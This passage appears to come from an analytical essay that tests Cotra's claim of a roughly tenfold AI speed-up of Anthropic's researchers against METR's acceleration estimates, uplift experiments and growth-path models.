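The first step separates software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. If software supplied a share s of the old growth and compute keeps growing as before, software must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total growth rate. That is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

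This step assumes that each AECI point represents the same percentage gain in effective compute at every level of the index. If points near the top have become easier to gain, effective compute may not be growing twice as fast.

Cotra then accounts for experiments by assuming that labour and experimental compute contribute equally and combine in fixed shares. If so, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, and a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times implies a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. The next table repeats the calculation with METR's estimates, counting only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

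| Overall acceleration | Part due to AI | Software's share of old growth | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | one half | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | all | two thirds | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | one half | 2.4 | 6 |
| 1.9 | 80% | two thirds | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 1.4 | 80% | one half | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 | 80% | two thirds | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Using one of METR's two headline estimates instead of the other roughly halves the required labour speed-up, but the assumption about experiments could raise it. If labour and compute are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, tripling the pace of software progress requires a 26-fold labour speed-up instead of a 9-fold one.

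In the last step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 but does not claim precision.

Jones's equation shows how much this step could matter. Suppose software efficiency used to triple each year, λ and β both equal 1, and staff and experimental compute grew just fast enough to sustain that pace. The labour speed-up then has to grow as follows.

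| Software speed-up | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 36 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 14 | 32 | 169 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 729 |

A tenfold speed-up is consistent with software progress running at a little over twice its old pace for about three months. If β were 0.5, the same requirements would take twice as long to build up. Better algorithms may also let the same chips run more experiments, which would lower the requirements further. But on these assumptions, AI could hardly have kept the overall pace doubled for the whole year. Its contribution more likely built up gradually, as METR's view of late 2025 also suggests.

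Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say internal models speed them up about 12-fold. Such self-reports have a poor record. METR found in 2025 that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers by 20%, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) considered the company's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Todd writes that when staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview that spring, Greenblatt put the true gain closer to 1.6-fold, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold.

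The old slowdown estimate is also out of date, and METR has struggled to replace it. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) found that many developers now refuse to take part in a study that sometimes requires them to work without AI. Those who remain probably benefit less from AI than average, which biases the measured speed-up downwards.

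A newer experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

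If the 2-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported for Opus 4.6 was right, multiplying the two figures gives a 3.6-fold gain. For a tenfold gain, Anthropic's stronger internal models would have to add another factor of almost three, or the initial gain would have to be larger. The task was also narrow and easy to check, so the gain on a whole research programme could be smaller.

The automation figures also give reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up. With AI doing 26% of the work in August, people would have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. That is possible if AI helps with almost all the work it does not lead. The internal models have also improved since August. Cotra's central point still holds, because labour is only one input, so any given acceleration requires a larger speed-up of researchers. The figure of ten is much less certain, and a figure between 2 and 10 fits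 the public evidence about as well.

### Why one faster year fits several curves

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace cannot show whether the acceleration compounds, because it is an average over about a year and many paths have the same average. The table gives four illustrative paths, with progress measured in months at the old pace. All four produce 22.8 months of progress in the first year.

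| Pace after October 2025 | Growth in effective compute | Progress in first 6 months | Pace after a year | Progress in next 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps once, then stays constant | exponential | 11.4 months | 1.9 | 5.7 months |
| Rises by equal amounts | super-exponential, finite | 8.7 months | 2.8 | 9.1 months |
| Rises by a constant percentage | double-exponential | 8.2 months | 3.2 | 11.2 months |
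| Rises hyperbolically | singular | 7.6 months | 4.3 | 27 months |

On the last path, effective compute reaches infinity less than four months after the year ends. Yet midway through the year, the three accelerating paths differ by only about a month of progress. Mythos Preview alone put Anthropic roughly four months ahead of its earlier trend, so the timing of one release can easily hide the difference.

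A single jump also has ordinary explanations. Developers began training models heavily with reinforcement learning in 2024. It used only a small part of their compute at the time, so they could increase it much faster than their total budgets. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. On that account, the faster pace was temporary and did not require AI to speed up research.

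The paths separate quickly after the first year. If Anthropic's pace stays near 1.9 through several more generations of models, a faster exponential will describe the period well. If it rises to 3 and then 5 on tests that the models have not saturated, while compute and staff grow no faster than before, the case for super-exponential growth will be much stronger. Even then, the data could not show that the curve goes to infinity, because returns measured over a finite range don't determine growth beyond it.

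Measuring the feedback itself could give an earlier answer. METR could repeat its fixed-task experiment with each new model and compare the speed-up with the rise in capability. If the speed-up per index point stayed constant, the strength of the loop would depend on how fast ideas get harder to find, but if it rose, the loop would be getting stronger. Companies could also publish the growth of algorithmic efficiency separately from training compute, along with the staff and experiments behind it. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but the company redacted them.
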